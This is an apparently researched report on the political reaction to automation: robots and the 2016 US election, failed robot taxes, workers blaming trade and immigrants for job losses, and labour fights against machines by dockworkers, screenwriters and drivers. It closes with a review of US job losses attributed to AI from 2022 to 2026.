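Frey and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the United States. They compared the rise in each commuting zone's exposure to robots between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. In the simplest comparison, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure moved 1.3 percentage points further towards Donald Trump than one at the 25th. The link remained when they controlled for manufacturing, Chinese imports, education and race, and when they compared places within the same state.

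They then estimated how the election would have gone with fewer new robots. They multiplied each county's exposure by their preferred estimate, 1.309 points of vote share per unit, and moved the resulting votes from Trump to Hillary Clinton. The table gives Trump's lead as a percentage of votes, with a minus sign where Clinton would have won.

| | Actual result | Exposure 10% lower | Exposure 75% lower | Exposure 95% lower |
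|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

With almost no increase in robots, Clinton would have won the presidency, but only by carrying Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point, so a slightly smaller estimate would have left Trump the winner. Without an instrument, the estimated effect is 0.545 points per unit instead of 1.309. With that smaller effect, only Michigan switches to Clinton, and Trump still wins with 290 electoral votes.

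The instrument behind the larger figure replaces each area's 2011 mix of industries with its 1980 mix but still uses American robot adoption. Anything else that happened to the same American industries while they were adopting robots could therefore distort the estimate. Frey and colleagues tried a second instrument based on robots in ten European countries, which should avoid that problem. With all the controls included, however, it predicted American exposure too poorly for the result to be useful. Its F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, was 1.0, and researchers usually want at least 10.

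The calculation also assumes that everything else would have stayed the same. Some factories that bought robots might otherwise have closed or moved abroad, which could have angered voters more. Frey and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the calculation. There is reasonable evidence that robots helped Trump, but it only weakly supports the claim that he would have lost without them.

Autor and colleagues had calculated that Trump would have lost the same three states if the trade shock had been smaller. Both calculations could be right, because in such a close election each of several causes could have been large enough to change the result.

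### Two attempts at a robot tax

In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 85% of Americans favoured limiting machines to dangerous jobs. But hardly anyone in Gallego and colleagues' Spanish survey wanted to slow technology at work. Perhaps many support a rule that spares people dangerous work but would not ask for slower progress in general.

Anelli and colleagues note that economic nationalists' plans to protect workers included taxes on companies that adopt robots. Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate in France's 2017 presidential election, also campaigned for a robot tax and won about 6% of the vote. The proposal did not reverse his party's collapse, which had other causes.

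In February 2017, the European Parliament voted on a report about legal rules for robotics. The draft had raised the idea of taxing robots to support and retrain the workers they displaced. Members rejected that idea and passed the rest by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The nonbinding resolution asked the European Commission to propose rules on matters such as who pays when a robot causes damage. It did not seek to reduce the number of robots.

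South Korea's 2017 tax plan, often called the world's first robot tax, reduced a subsidy. Firms that invested in automation equipment could claim a tax credit of 3% to 7%, depending on their size. The government extended the credit but cut the rate by up to two percentage points. A firm buying a $100,000 machine would lose at most $2,000 and still receive some credit. This made robots slightly more expensive, so it was at most a very weak limit on deployment.

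### Blaming trade and immigrants for automation

Robots therefore changed how people voted but led to little policy on robots. One explanation is that people blamed the damage on something else. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, only 3 of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation opposed immigration and trade agreements more than other workers did, even in jobs that imports barely affect, such as teaching and waiting tables. This is only a correlation, but import competition can't easily explain it.

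In 2018, public discussion mostly blamed trade for the loss of American factory jobs. In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, Mutz (2021) ran two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, that changed whether participants attributed job losses to trade or to automation. This changed their support for trade, how upset they were about the losses and whether they believed tariffs could bring the jobs back. Blaming trade for even a single lost job strengthened white Americans' sense that their country was superior to others.

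A politician who blames job losses on trade can name a foreign culprit and propose a remedy. Automation has no foreign culprit unless the machines come from abroad. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that people want redistribution in response to domestic automation and regulation in response to foreign-made automation.

Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, starts from a decade of surveys in which Americans viewed technology favourably despite worrying about jobs. Wu argues that people who like technology try to protect workers through policies against outsiders instead of restricting technology. But as Ladreit summarises the results, a news story about automation had no average effect on support for restricting trade or immigration, though Republicans and Democrats responded differently. The story did increase demand for limits on companies' use of new technology.

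People who know that machines threaten jobs can still treat immigrants worse as a result. *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in which participants decided which workers a company should lay off. They chose a larger percentage of immigrants when the company was introducing automation than when it was restructuring. Correcting people's beliefs about the cause of job losses may therefore not be enough to redirect their hostility.

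### Naming the machine did not create much demand for limits

In three studies, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether showing people evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs would change the policies they wanted. Participants came to see automation as a greater threat to American jobs. However, they kept their views on immigration and trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), and did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for technological change, as Zhang explains in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

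Ladreit's experiment isolates the effect of attributing layoffs to automation. About 3,000 Americans took part in 2022, and the two main groups read that a food manufacturer was laying off a fifth of its staff. One version gave no reason, and the other said that machines would replace the workers. Earlier experiments had mostly compared an automation story with one in which nobody lost a job, so they couldn't separate the effect of the layoffs from the effect of their cause.

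On average, naming machines as the cause of job losses did not increase support for retraining, financial help, regulation of firms, higher taxes on them, tariffs or immigration limits. It made readers more likely to think the firm was justified and more worried about American jobs in general, but no more worried about their own. People who said they had already lost work to robots or foreign competition were more nationalist than others when the story gave no cause, but not when it named machines.

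Misattribution therefore helps to explain why people who lost out to robots supported nationalist parties, but not why people who knew about the machines still asked for so little. Many of them seem to have accepted automation as a legitimate business decision that would mostly affect other people. Wu's result is the main exception. Ladreit may have missed it by asking about regulating "the ways in which firms operate", which is much vaguer than a limit on new technology.

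This evidence is consistent with technology's threat to jobs not having been a prominent political issue. *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences*, a study based on US survey experiments, describes the threat that way and adds that strong party loyalties may keep voters from switching candidates over an issue.

### Whether welfare spending softens the reaction

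Governments could also try to reduce the anger by compensating people who lose out. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) combined surveys of voters in rich democracies with data on government spending. Workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for right-wing populists, and more generous spending did little to change that.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to prevent a backlash with higher benefits, but it does not show that compensation never works. Governments often spend more where the problem is worse, which makes spending look less effective than it is. National totals also give little indication of whether the money reached the workers displaced by machines. Margalit had that information for American trade layoffs and found that help softened the reaction.

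Much welfare spending may not reach the voters whom automation pushes toward the radical right. In the European Social Survey, automation risk increased radical-right voting among people who said they were coping on their present income. They still had something to lose, and unemployment benefits do little for someone who has a job and fears a worse one. The Brookings review cites research in which the effect of automation on political polarisation depended on wages and the stability of employment contracts. Protecting the quality of jobs might therefore do more to limit this effect than paying people after they lose their jobs.

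Colantone is more hopeful about robots than about trade, because firms that adopt robots prosper and could in principle pay for redistribution. But a government still has to tax those gains, and voters have to believe that they will receive the money. Compensation is popular, even if it does not win back people who have turned to the radical right. In Ladreit's study, close to three quarters of the people who read about layoffs with no stated cause supported retraining and financial help.

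### How AI could differ from robots

Some employers now name AI when they announce layoffs, which makes it harder for politicians to blame those losses on immigrants or imports. If blaming the wrong cause protected robots from regulation, it will protect AI less. Wu's experiment suggests that some people who learn that technology is the cause will want limits on how companies use it.

Voters are also more likely to know the leading AI companies than the company that made the robots in their local factory. For voters outside the United States and China, most of these AI companies are foreign. If Chaudoin and Mangini are right about foreign-made automation, Europeans who lose work to American AI may be more willing to regulate it than Americans are. That would reverse the pattern in trade, where the United States imposed the tariffs.

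But people may accept AI even when they know it is the cause of job losses. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran an experiment with 6,000 people to test whether AI could provoke a backlash like the one against globalisation. They found that voters preferred AI to moving jobs abroad, but also that differences between the parties were growing. An employer who blames AI might even escape some criticism, since Ladreit's readers found layoffs more justified when machines were the reason.

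Ladreit's readers may not stay calm about their own jobs. Industrial robots mainly threatened factory workers and a few other groups, so most people were right to think that a robot would not replace them. AI can already do parts of many more occupations, and voters who use it at work can see how much of their job it does.

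## Farm labourers, dockworkers, screenwriters and drivers: occupations that fought a machine

Governments put hardly any limits on industrial robots, but some occupations have won limits on the machines that threatened them. American dockworkers, screenwriters and drivers won theirs before machines had taken many of their jobs. English farm labourers had already lost much of their winter work when they rose up against threshing machines in 1830, and they won no law. Success seems to have depended more on what the workers could block than on how many jobs they had lost.

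### The threshing-machine riots of 1830 to 1832

Labourers threshed grain by hand through the winter to separate it from its husks, and this work could provide up to half their income in those months. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought many more after 1810 as the machines became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and women and boys could do much of the work that remained.

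The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830. Rural workers and craftsmen set fires, looted, attacked officials and broke machines, in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots of 1830–32. They used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to count the machines in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so the researchers used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, though they had seen just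 as much unrest before.

By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, far above the parish average of 0.3. But the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had a published advertisement that mentioned one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per actual machine. The evidence that machines caused unrest is good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

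Farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, so the loss was widespread as well as severe. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Their summary table gives an average of 12.8%, so the lower figures probably measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. On either reading, the machines were associated with about two extra percentage points of unemployment.

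The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Parliament did not restrict the machines, and hardly any labourers could vote. Caprettini and Voth cite research linking the riots to the political reforms that followed, but those reforms did not restrict how farmers threshed.

Fear of arson may have discouraged farmers from adopting machines even though the law did not. A 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The abstract and conclusions of the published article omit this finding, so it deserves less confidence than the paper's other findings.

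### The dockworkers' contract of 2024 to 2030

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts. S&P Global (2023) put their number at 45,000, while FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* counts 24,000 who handle containers. They went on strike for three days in October 2024, ending with a tentative deal on pay and an extension of the old contract to January 15, which left time to negotiate over automation (Schuler, 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*). Nearly 99% of voting members approved the final contract (Fortune, 2025), which raises the top hourly rate from $39 to $63 over six years.

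These workers had not lost their jobs to fully automated terminals, because their previous contract already banned them. They were defending an old limit and trying to extend it to semi-automated cranes. USMX's *Master Contract*, the agreement between the union and the employers' alliance, runs until September 30, 2030. Its main terms on technology are:

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction."
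- They may not use remotely operated cranes to move containers between ship and shore.
- They may not introduce other new technology until they have agreed staffing and job protections with the union, or an arbitrator has settled the matter.
- They may run new yard cranes remotely, but a union member must control the movement of the cargo. Each crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

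An employer that wants new equipment must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute, and any unresolved issue goes to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. Even if the dispute goes through every stage, the employer can get a binding ruling in about seven months, plus the time the hearing takes. The contract delays partial automation and adds a staffing cost, but it does not ban it.

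Requiring one person per crane can remove much of the saving in staffing costs, because a remote operator could otherwise look after several cranes in turn.

An employer that breaks the technology rules owes a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is roughly the basic pay of 28 full-time dockworkers at the top rate of $63 an hour, so a large terminal might save more than the fine by automating. But if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation, the union may also stop work, which would cost the terminal far more.

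Dockworkers had already negotiated compensation for one labour-saving technology, the shipping container. Under the contract, employers still pay three royalties, dating from 1960, 1971 and 1977, each of up to a dollar per ton of container cargo that union members did not pack or unpack. Two of them supplement dockworkers' wages, and the third pays for health care. The money comes from the companies that use containers, and dockworkers don't have to prove that they lost a job to containers, whereas workers seeking Trade Adjustment Assistance had to prove that trade was the cause.

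West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, also control access to major ports, but they had allowed more automation earlier. At one terminal in Long Beach, California, autonomous trucks and cranes entirely replace human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The West Coast union later tried to offset its concessions, with less success, S&P Global reported. It seems easier for workers to keep a machine out than to win back jobs after employers have installed it.

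### The screenwriters' AI clauses of 2023 and 2026

The Writers Guild of America, a union of several thousand film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023. ChatGPT was then about five months old, so AI could have replaced few of them. The strike lasted for months and halted much of the entertainment industry. In October, 99% of voting members approved a contract with the studios that included rules on AI (Michigan Public, 2023). The writers had won a binding limit less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the tariffs of 2018 came 16 years after China joined the World Trade Organization.

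Under the 2023 contract, AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio can't reduce a writer's credit by generating a first draft and hiring the writer to fix it. If a studio gives a writer AI-generated material, it must say so. It can't require writers to use AI, but a writer may choose to if the studio agrees. Studios can still experiment with AI, but the contract removes one way of saving money with it.

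The limit has survived a renegotiation. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides reached a new deal in April 2026, within weeks and without a strike. It runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual. According to the WGA, it keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds one. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union in writing, and the union can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The deal does not give the union a right to refuse the licence or require the studio to pay writers.

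Meanwhile, writers had less work. The WGA says a contraction in the industry reduced the number of jobs and strained its health fund, but it does not attribute the contraction to AI. The health fund became a main issue in the 2026 talks. Under the resulting deal, most minimum rates will rise by about 11% over four years, compared with 62% over six years for dockworkers at the top rate. According to the WGA's 2026 announcement of the vote, 90% of the 4,738 voters backed the deal.

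Staffing rules help writers more directly than rules about AI, which do little for them if studios make fewer shows. The 2026 contract extends an existing staffing requirement to more programmes, which must now employ two writers during production in addition to the writer in charge. This protects those jobs from budget cuts as well as from AI.

### Driverless taxis: unions defend rules that already exist

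Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. It had about 3,000 vehicles in 11 cities in 2026, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*. Massachusetts alone has more than 70,000 unionised drivers who work through apps such as Uber. No driverless taxi service operates there, so these drivers were acting on job losses they expected.

The drivers' strongest asset was existing law. Vital City notes that New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey still require a self-driving car to have someone in the driver's seat who can take over, which makes a driverless taxi pointless as a business. Drivers therefore only need to stop politicians from making the rule changes Waymo needs.

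New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to let companies run robotaxis outside New York City. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reported that she withdrew the plan in February. Her office cited conversations with stakeholders, including in the legislature. But she was also seeking unions' support for car insurance reform, according to a New York Times report cited in Route Fifty's *Across New York, debate about the inevitability of driverless cars begins* (2026). In the city, Waymo's permits to test cars with safety drivers expired in March. The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo* attributes the company's exclusion to the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions.

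Massachusetts followed a similar course with less publicity. The governor's office had planned to allow driverless taxis through an economic development bill, but it dropped the clause in the spring after union leaders met the state's economic development secretary. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) bases this account on a Boston Globe report published at the end of November. Unions have had less success in tightening the law. In March, legislators sent a House bill requiring a human back-up driver to a study from which it was unlikely to return.

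Outside the Northeast, the Teamsters, a union that represents truckers and many other drivers, also helped defeat bills to allow driverless vehicles in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. An Illinois bill that the union opposed failed later.

Drivers have a harder task where the law already allows driverless cars or does not mention them, because they have to persuade politicians to add a limit. In September 2026, Minneapolis was considering an ordinance that would require a human safety monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every robotaxi (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). Politicians in Boston and Seattle have also proposed city bans or rules that would have the same effect as a ban. In Washington, D.C., which still requires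 a human operator, a council bill would allow a limited number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile. The local Teamsters opposed even this limited bill because it would open a market that is now closed to driverless cars.

Robotaxis keep spreading elsewhere. About half the country permits self-driving cars, and Waymo announced eight more cities for 2026. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* warned that driverless cars could become common in Republican states but rare or illegal in Democratic ones. Congress could override many of the state restrictions, but it had not passed a law by the summer despite the Trump administration's support for the industry.

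### Driverless trucks: California lifts its ban

The same union suffered a setback over trucks in California, which had been the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had banned those weighing 10,001 pounds or more. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, attributes the ban partly to unions' long-running objections about jobs.

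California's legislature twice passed bills that would have banned large driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024 (Safety+Health, *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*). That left any limit up to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which adopted rules allowing driverless trucks on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must still complete up to 500,000 miles of testing and make a documented case that their trucks are safe (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

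The Teamsters sued in August, arguing that the administration had adopted the rules improperly. The union says about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). That estimate comes from a party to the lawsuit, and few if any Californian truckers had yet lost work to a driverless truck.

The truckers had the legislature's support, but the governor could block a new ban, and an agency under the same governor could remove the old one.

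### Whether jobs or safety decided these disputes

Unions that oppose driverless vehicles rarely argue only about jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) found that labour groups had stalled legislation in at least eight states by raising worries about jobs, road safety and local control.

Survey results differ on which worry about driverless cars matters most to the public. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) describes research from the University of California San Diego in which people worried more about jobs than about safety, and 85% thought driverless cars would put ride-hailing and delivery drivers out of work. MASSterList's *Speed bump for Waymo* reports a March 2026 poll of 500 Massachusetts voters in which safety was a top concern. Three quarters opposed driverless vehicles in the state, and 68% wanted a human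 operator on board. A coalition of unions paid for the poll. Waymo, which also has an interest in the issue, replied that opinion "completely flips" once people can use the service.

Some opposition to driverless cars would exist without unions. In San Francisco, where Waymo already operates, traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power cut brought the company public scrutiny, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

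A proposal's terms can help to distinguish a concern for safety from a wish to protect jobs. A rule concerned only with safety could set a maximum crash rate and let companies decide how to meet it. The Minneapolis proposal instead requires a person in the car and regulates that person's pay. These terms fit the view of Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, that protecting drivers' jobs is a bigger motive there than safety.

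Rival companies have also joined in. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reports that Uber, which wants to stop Waymo from getting too far ahead, is lobbying for laws that require networks to combine robotaxis with human drivers. Drivers may have won more than they could have alone, because the industry was divided and safety fears gave politicians a reason to side with drivers that appealed to passengers.

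### Why small groups can win before many jobs disappear

| Workers | Losses when they acted | Means | Limit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English farm labourers, the largest occupation in most counties | Much of their winter income from threshing | Riots and arson | None in law, possibly slower adoption | Perhaps decades |
| 24,000 to 45,000 dockworkers | None to full automation, which their contract already banned | Three-day strike | Ban on full automation, agreed staffing for other technology | Renewed until September 2030 |
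| Several thousand screenwriters | Few or none to AI | Strike of several months | Rules on credit, disclosure and use of AI | From 2023, renewed until May 2030 |
| Taxi and app drivers, over 70,000 in Massachusetts alone | None in states that require a human operator | Lobbying | Existing requirement kept | Still in force in late 2026 |
| California truckers | Few or none | Lobbying, then a lawsuit | Ban on heavy driverless vehicles | Ended in April 2026 |

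Concentrated losses help to explain why these groups organised. A dockworker replaced by a crane may lose a career that pays $63 an hour. If the port doesn't use the crane, millions of shoppers each pay slightly more for imported goods, and few of them would notice. Dockworkers therefore have a strong reason to fight for a limit on cranes, while shoppers have almost no reason to oppose it, even if it costs them more in total than it saves the dockworkers.

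But concentrated losses are an incomplete explanation, because farm labourers had them too. Dockworkers could also stop valuable trade. Ships can't wait long to unload, and one contract covers every major port from Maine to Texas, so a shipping line could not easily avoid the strike by using another port on that coast. Writers had less leverage, since a studio can survive for a while on finished scripts and old programmes. That may be why their strike lasted months instead of days.

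Drivers can't stall the economy in the same way, and Waymo does not employ them as taxi drivers. They relied instead on laws in some states that required a human at the wheel. A driver's licence is easy to get, but these laws effectively reserved the work for people who had one. Politicians who might not have risked passing a new ban could leave the old rule in place.

A forum commenter argued in 2023 that the AI industry would need only one friendly branch of government to block new limits. That holds where AI is already legal. Where the law requires a human, workers need only one friendly branch to keep the requirement, and a company that wants to use AI instead needs every branch to agree to change it. Many professions, including medicine and law, have such requirements, and California has gone further by passing laws to protect teachers and nurses.

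All of these limits restrict deployment in particular jobs and places, and some are stronger than others. The dockworkers' contract bans a whole class of machines for six years, but only at ports whose employers signed it. The writers' rules bind only the studios that bargain with their union, so other producers can use AI as they like. Both unions will have to defend their limits again when their contracts expire in 2030.

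### Occupations with nothing to block

Translators and call-centre workers face AI without most of these advantages. Many translators are freelancers who rarely meet one another. If some went on strike, clients could send their texts to translators abroad or to a program. The law seldom requires a human translator outside courts and some official documents. Call-centre workers share an employer, so they can unionise more easily, but companies have been moving their jobs abroad for decades and can redirect calls during a strike.

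If bargaining power matters as much as the four disputes suggest, these workers could lose many more jobs than dockworkers without winning a comparable limit. This prediction is based on how their work is organised, and the disputes can't prove it. All four grew large enough to be recorded, so they are little evidence of how often workers give in quietly. Caprettini and Voth mention telephone operators and secretaries as more recent examples of workers who were displaced gradually and made up a small part of the workforce. They call unrest over technological unemployment rare so far.

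Workers may also leave instead of fighting. In the half of English parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, each threshing machine was associated with only about a third as many extra riots as in the more distant half. The link between machines and riots was also weaker where less common land had been fenced off and labourers could still keep a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons did not use the soil instrument, and Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

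A translator whose clients switch to AI may similarly find work in editing, teaching or marketing, and never ask for limits on AI. Finding that work becomes harder if AI also reduces hiring in those occupations. Translators still couldn't shut a port as dockworkers can, but they would share a grievance with many other office workers, and all of them can vote, unlike most farm labourers in 1830.

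## Job losses to AI in the United States, 2022 to 2026

By late 2026 AI had displaced some American workers, but too few to show in the national unemployment rate. Employers had blamed it for about 214,000 announced job cuts since 2023, in a country with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The clearest sign of displacement was that employment had weakened among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Researchers still disagreed about how much of this weakening was due to AI.

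### How unemployment fell while hiring stalled

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The report's October edition puts the threshold for a statistically significant monthly change at about 122,000 jobs, so the November decline is too small to distinguish from no change.

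The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force, meaning everyone who is working or unemployed, that is unemployed. People generally count as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. An unemployed person who stops looking leaves the labour force, which lowers the rate even though that person hasn't found a job.

| Thousands of people | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
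|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 163,760 | 163,637 | −123 |
| Unemployed | 7,781 | 6,868 | −913 |
| Labour force | 171,541 | 170,505 | −1,036 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% | −0.5 points |

Employment barely changed, so the unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank. If employment had fallen by the same amount but the labour force had stayed at its 2025 size, 7.9 million people would have been unemployed and the rate would have risen to 4.6%. Economists call this a fall for the wrong reason, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

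The shrinkage probably has little to do with AI. In *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (2026), Wolfers points to retiring baby boomers and to net migration, which turned negative in 2025. With fewer people entering the labour force, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. For decades it needed about 100,000 a month, but recent estimates range from 77,000 to slightly below zero. Employers added an average of 47,000 a month in the three months to November, which on most of those estimates was enough to bring unemployment down.

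Workers discouraged by AI cannot account for most of the missing million either. In November, only 328,000 people had stopped looking for work because they believed no jobs were available. Part of the fall may be statistical, because the bureau introduces new population estimates each January and the share of people in the labour force has barely changed since then.

But a shrinking labour force can hide displacement. If enough people retire or leave the country, employers can replace some of them with software without unemployment rising.

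The rate is also a poor measure of how hard it is to find work. About 28% of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks in November. That is the highest share outside a recession since 1950, according to an economist at the job site Indeed quoted in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, records the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, as Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694, or about 5%.

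AI's share grew partly because other layoffs fell. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in those 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year before, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The 2025 total was unusually high. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government.

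The monthly count swings widely. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and about 21,000 in November. AI's ability to replace workers can't have changed that much from month to month, so a few large announcements probably drive the swings. A company can also announce several years of cuts at once. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, says consumer-goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in connecting AI and automation to their long-term plans.

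Employers may blame AI for job cuts it did not cause, since investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that it has too few customers. In *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026), Kate Fortmueller, who researches film and television labour, says that AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that chief executives already wanted. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI, so their workers lose their jobs because of AI even though no program has taken over their tasks.

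Some employers may instead hide AI's role. In 2025, New York began asking about AI on WARN notices, which give advance notice of mass layoffs. Giella reports that no employer cited AI in the following year. AI very likely contributed to some of those layoffs, since many companies were telling investors and journalists that it had.

Even taken at face value, the announced cuts attributed to AI made up less than 1% of all US layoffs from January to November. This estimate assumes that employers laid off about 1.6 million people every month, as they did in September 2026.

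Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, has counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That count leaves out jobs that employers never advertise and those they leave empty when someone quits. The bank's economists have also modelled AI's net effect on jobs, which should include some of these losses. In June they estimated it at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

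The China trade shock eliminated an estimated 18,000 to 24,000 jobs a month between 2000 and 2007. Goldman estimated that AI was eliminating jobs at roughly half that pace, though in a larger workforce. That is a bigger effect than one would expect from the unemployment rate, but the estimate depends on one bank's model.

AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that employment in the types of construction needed for data centres has grown since 2022 by 319,000 jobs more than construction's usual trend. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers could take them.

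### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns people just starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for about one in six American workers. They grouped employees by age and by how much of their occupation's work AI could do, and tracked each group's employment from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

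Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no sign of economy-wide job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. More experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

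The 19% is the fall in young people's employment in the more exposed occupations relative to their employment in the rest. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below 1. Close to half of the gap therefore comes from growth in other occupations, so the 19% does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared.

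Employers seem to have created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to help with their work. Employment of young workers fell most in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI can reproduce easily, and employment of experienced workers rose in jobs that depend on what people learn through practice.

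The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studied the whole labour market instead. Its researchers measured how fast the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations at greatest risk. After 33 months, the researchers found a broadly stable labour market. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI was in wide use, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Exposure to AI was unrelated to changes in employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the lab's 2026 analysis still found no connection.

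The Yale and Stanford results can both be right. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 80 are aged 22 to 25. If the young group shrinks by 11%, the occupation loses about nine jobs, but 1% growth among the other 920 workers replaces them. The occupation's share of the workforce stays the same, although it has become harder to enter.

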